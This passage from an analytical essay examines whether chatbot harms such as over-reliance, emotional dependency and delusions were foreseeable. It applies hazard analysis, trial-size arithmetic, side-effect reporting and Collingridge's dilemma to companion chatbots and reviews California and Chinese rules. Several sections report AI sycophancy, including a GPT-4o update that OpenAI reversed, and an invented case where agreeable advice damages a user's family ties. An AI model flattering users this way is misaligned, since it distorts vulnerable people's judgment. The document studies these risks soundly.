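These unnamed harms mostly take time to develop. Weidinger and colleagues said they expected to miss such risks. The outside testing of GPT-4o was also poorly suited to finding them. More than 100 people took part between March and June 2024, but the first of the four phases allowed only a single exchange at a time, and the whole program was shorter than many of the relationships that later went wrong.

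This record supports a different judgment for each failure. Over-reliance was largely a failure of foresight. Bainbridge had explained the problem 40 years earlier, and OpenAI described it accurately but launched GPT-4 without measuring it. OpenAI did act on the warning to some extent, and the lawyers who kept filing invented cases after 2023 share the responsibility.

Emotional dependency became foreseeable more gradually. By February 2023, Replika's users had shown how painful losing a chatbot could be, and by August 2024 OpenAI had seen hints of attachment in its own testing. The case for calling dependency a failure of foresight is weaker for earlier users of general assistants, because few people expected a program for writing emails to become a companion.

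The earliest delusions are better described as an epistemic accident. OpenAI assumed that people benefit from replies they like, which was reasonable for most uses, and one editorial based on a gut feeling did not stand out enough to overturn that assumption. But the main parts of an explanation were in print by August 2023. The *GPT-4 System Card* mentions sycophancy in a footnote and cites evidence that it can get worse in larger models, and Østergaard had described who might be harmed. OpenAI had direct evidence of a problem once users began sending its leaders strange emails in March 2025, so delusions that began after that look more like failures of foresight.

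### Guide words

Developers can look for hazards systematically instead of relying on someone's intuition. One method is the hazard and operability study, which engineers in the British chemical industry developed in the 1960s. A team takes one function of a system, states what it should do, and applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "late". For a pipe that should carry coolant to a tank, "more" means too much coolant. The team then asks what could cause that, what would follow, and what would prevent it.

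The same method works on a companion chatbot. In an invented example, a woman called Nadia uses an app whose memory function is meant to retrieve what she has said about her life and use it in the reply.

| Guide word | What happens | Possible harm | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | The chatbot retrieves nothing | Nadia feels that a friend has forgotten her | Tell her that memory is unavailable |
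| More | It mentions her divorce in every conversation | She can't stop dwelling on it | Let her raise painful subjects first |
| Late | It asks about her mother's treatment after her mother has died | Sudden distress | Check old facts before relying on them |
| Other than | It treats a character in her short story as a real brother | Later replies build on a false belief | Store fiction separately |
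| Part of | It retrieves quarrels with her sister but few pleasant visits | She gets advice based on a distorted picture | Ask about the other visits |

The first four rows describe faults that an engineer could find and fix, but the problem in the last row can occur even when everything works. Suppose Nadia sees her sister 30 times a year and quarrels with her on six of those visits. She tells the chatbot about all six quarrels, because she is upset, but about only two of the 24 pleasant visits. The chatbot stores everything correctly. Quarrels occurred on 75% of the eight visits in its memory, but on only 20% of all the visits that year.

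In December, Nadia asks whether she should spend New Year with her sister. The chatbot replies kindly that these visits often seem to leave her upset and that staying at home would be fine. She stays at home, and her sister is hurt and invites her less often. The two therefore have fewer pleasant visits, and when they next meet they quarrel about New Year. The chatbot's stored picture was wrong at first, but it becomes more accurate as Nadia acts on the chatbot's advice.

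No component has broken, and Nadia has not said anything untrue. Dohnány and colleagues call for research on risks of this kind, which neither the human nor the chatbot would produce alone. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) similarly attributes the harm to the combined effect of a series of exchanges in which each reply is appropriate. A friend could hear the same one-sided account, but might also have met the sister.

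A developer who has found the hazard can turn it into a test. The tester gives a chatbot Nadia's eight stories and checks whether it asks about other visits before advising her. The analysis can't show how often such harm occurs or how serious it is, and it will produce dozens of rows about trivial problems. It also depends on the team's imagination. Engineers working alone might never think of "part of" in this way, so the team should include clinicians and people who use companions.

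### Cataract calls and insulin doses

Researchers have applied this approach to healthcare chatbots. Aftab, Shah and Habli (2021), in *Classification of Failures in the Perception of Conversational Agents (CAs)*, sorted the ways these systems can mishear or misunderstand a patient. Aftab (2025), in *Safety Assurance for Patient-Facing Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)*, analyzed a system used in British hospitals, which he calls Hinata. The system telephones patients after cataract surgery, asks about five symptoms, such as severe pain and flashing lights, and decides whether they need to see a clinician.

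Aftab traced the flow of information from the patient's speech to the final decision and applied five guide words: omission, commission, early, late and value (the information is wrong). He grouped the results into four causes of failure: the software could misunderstand what a patient meant or record a symptom incorrectly, and the human supervisor could enter the wrong decision or delay a referral. These could lead to four hazards: failing to refer a patient who needs care, referring one who doesn't, referring too late, and confusing one patient with another.

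He then worked with clinicians and Hinata's developers in a series of workshops to score each hazard's severity and likelihood from 1 to 5. A missed referral scored 4 for severity, because the patient could lose some of their sight, and 2 for likelihood. The product, 8, meant the developers should reduce the risk further. An unnecessary referral scored 2 on both scales, and its product of 4 was acceptable.

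One of the resulting requirements was that the software recognize at least 90% of the patient statements that matter most, which by itself would allow it to miss one in ten. Aftab relies on other safeguards to catch the rest, including reading a summary back to the patient and having people review calls. But reviewers check calls where the software is uncertain, plus a routine sample. If the software is confidently wrong and the patient doesn't correct the summary, nobody may notice the error.

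Aftab's analysis of another system, which calculates insulin doses for pregnant women with diabetes, exposed the same weakness. If the program misread a number as another plausible one with high confidence, its range checks would not catch the error. He therefore marked that part of the safety argument as unfinished. This is a good reason to use the method, since an ordinary test report might have shown only the checks that passed.

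The evidence that the method works is still limited. In two interviews, three people evaluated the Hinata analysis and judged its hazards realistic, but nobody has shown that hospitals using the method have fewer accidents. The method is also easier to apply to Hinata than to a companion chatbot. An analyst can say what the correct record would be, because a patient either has severe pain or doesn't, but nobody can specify the correct reply to a lonely person in the same way. The harm to Nadia involved no incorrect record.

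### How many people a trial needs

Hazard analysis suggests which failures to look for, but only real use can show how often they happen. In a staged release, a developer gives a product to a few people, checks the results, and then releases it to larger groups. After the failed GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would sometimes add a stage in which volunteers try a model and comment on it before launch.

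The size of each stage limits what it can find. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in 10,000. The chance that *n* users include at least one such case is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)<sup>*n*</sup>

If a harm affects one user in 10,000, a test with 100 people has about a 1% chance of including at least one case. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 30,000 people. A harm this rare would still affect 50,000 people in a product with 500 million users.

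If the same illness also occurs without the chatbot, seeing a case does not show that the chatbot caused it. Suppose one person in 10,000 would develop the illness in a year anyway, and the chatbot raises this to two. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, a trial would need about 235,000 people in each group. Most university researchers could not run a trial that large, but a company with 500 million users would need about 0.1% of them for both groups combined.

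A trial's length matters as much as its size, because a two-week trial with 470,000 people will miss a harm that takes a year to appear. A developer could instead give a feature such as memory to a randomly chosen group of users in January and to the rest the following January. During that year, the second group would provide a comparison without the feature. This design is easier to defend than one that withholds something useful forever, because everyone would eventually get the feature.

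Such a trial would need to measure more than clicks and ratings. With users' consent, researchers could ask about sleep and contact with friends, and link the answers to hospital records. An independent committee would need the power to stop the trial if one group did badly. Excluding people with a history of psychosis would protect them during the trial, but the developer would then learn nothing about the people most at risk, who will be able to use the product after launch.

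### Reports after release

Drug companies face the same limits. Their trials usually include a few thousand people, so rare side effects often appear only after a drug goes on sale. After thalidomide caused severe birth defects around 1960, several countries set up systems for doctors to report suspected side effects, including Britain's Yellow Card scheme in 1964.

Reports alone can't give a rate, because nobody knows how many cases go unreported. Drug safety analysts look for problems that make up an unexpectedly large share of the reports about one drug. Applying this to chatbots, suppose 40 of the 800 reports about one product mention several nights without sleep, compared with 40 of the 4,000 reports about all others. That is 5% against 1%, a ratio of 5, which would justify an investigation. It would not prove that the product keeps people awake, because a newspaper might recently have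 run a story about that chatbot and insomnia, or the chatbot might be popular with night-shift workers.

A useful report would record which model the person used, whether memory was on, how long they talked, how they had been sleeping, and whether they had been ill before. The 185 accounts from the Human Line Project illustrate the need for these details, because the form for relatives apparently had no question about earlier diagnoses. The model version is particularly important because companies change their products so often. Without it, reports about a faulty update would be hard to separate from reports about earlier versions.

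Researchers can also search for cases instead of waiting for reports. The Danish study's search of patient records included misspellings such as "ChatGBT". According to Petrova, it found 181 notes about 126 patients, and two researchers read the notes independently. In 11 of the 38 cases of possible harm, the patient's delusions had become worse. A hospital could repeat such a search every month at little cost. The search would be most useful if doctors asked every patient about chatbots, because the records would then also include people who used them without trouble.

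All of these methods find harm after it has happened. They can shorten the time between the first cases and a correction, but only if someone has the authority to demand one.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge explained why such corrections often come too late. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people and businesses depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

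Dependency is an unusually bad case of Collingridge's dilemma, because the harm itself makes correction harder. Chatbot software is easy to change. A company can replace a model for hundreds of millions of people overnight, and OpenAI reversed the April 2025 update within days. But when it removed GPT-4o that August, some users were so attached to the model that the company brought it back.

Over-reliance may become entrenched in a similar way. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, one of whom wrote that over-reliance "evolves silently and becomes self-reinforcing". For example, a firm can't easily stop using a chatbot for its accounts once it no longer employs anyone who can do them by hand.

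Collingridge proposed making mistakes easy to discover and reverse instead of trying to predict everything. He favored technologies that people could still change after adopting them. For a companion app, that might mean keeping old versions available for a while, letting users take their conversation history elsewhere, and encouraging them to keep other sources of company.

OpenAI releases products early and improves them as it learns. The *GPT-4 System Card* describes the launch as a balance between reducing risk, allowing good uses and learning from deployment. Laboratory tests will always leave something out, and early release can reveal problems they miss. But it also makes users the subjects of an experiment, so it is justified only if the company measures what happens to them and acts on the results.

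A third response, known as responsible innovation, tries to improve early predictions by involving a wider range of people. Weidinger and colleagues present their list of risks as part of that effort. Critics can fairly reply that more participants will produce more warnings, some of them false. The record for chatbots also suggests that ignorance was not always the obstacle. The developer had named over-reliance and emotional dependency as dangers while the product was still fairly easy to change, but it had no rule requiring it to find out how serious they were.

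### What the law asks for

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers systems that give humanlike replies and can meet a person's social needs over repeated conversations, which may include some general assistants. As passed, it requires companies to tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Companies may not operate a companion chatbot without a plan for responding to suicidal thoughts, which they must publish and which must include referrals to crisis services. If a company knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind them at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break.

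From July 2027, companies must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals their chatbots made. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law does not require a trial of the chatbot before release, a test for sycophancy, or any report on delusions or dependency.

China's internet regulator proposed much broader duties in draft rules published for comment in December 2025. Companies would be barred from designing chatbots to replace social contact or to encourage addiction. They would have to watch for signs of extreme emotion and dependency, intervene when they found them, and remind users to take a break after two hours. If a user mentioned suicide, a person would have to take over the conversation. Companies would also have to give notice or make a public statement when they shut down a companion service.

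The draft also required a safety assessment when a company launched such a service, made a major change to it, or reached one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. This comes closest to a staged release, because the company must reassess safety as the product grows. The assessment's value would depend on what it covered, since a company that had not thought of Nadia's problem could complete one without finding it. Constant monitoring of users' emotions also reduces their privacy, especially in a country where the state can demand the records.

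Time limits work better against some harms than others. A reminder after two or three hours might help someone who would otherwise stay up all night, but Nadia could talk to her companion for ten minutes a day and never see the reminder.

California's annual reports will be hard to interpret. If a company's crisis referrals rise from 10,000 to 20,000, a larger share of its users may be in distress, or it may have more users or a better detector. A regulator could tell these apart only by also requiring companies to report the number of users, the dates of major updates, and an estimate of how many cases the detector misses.
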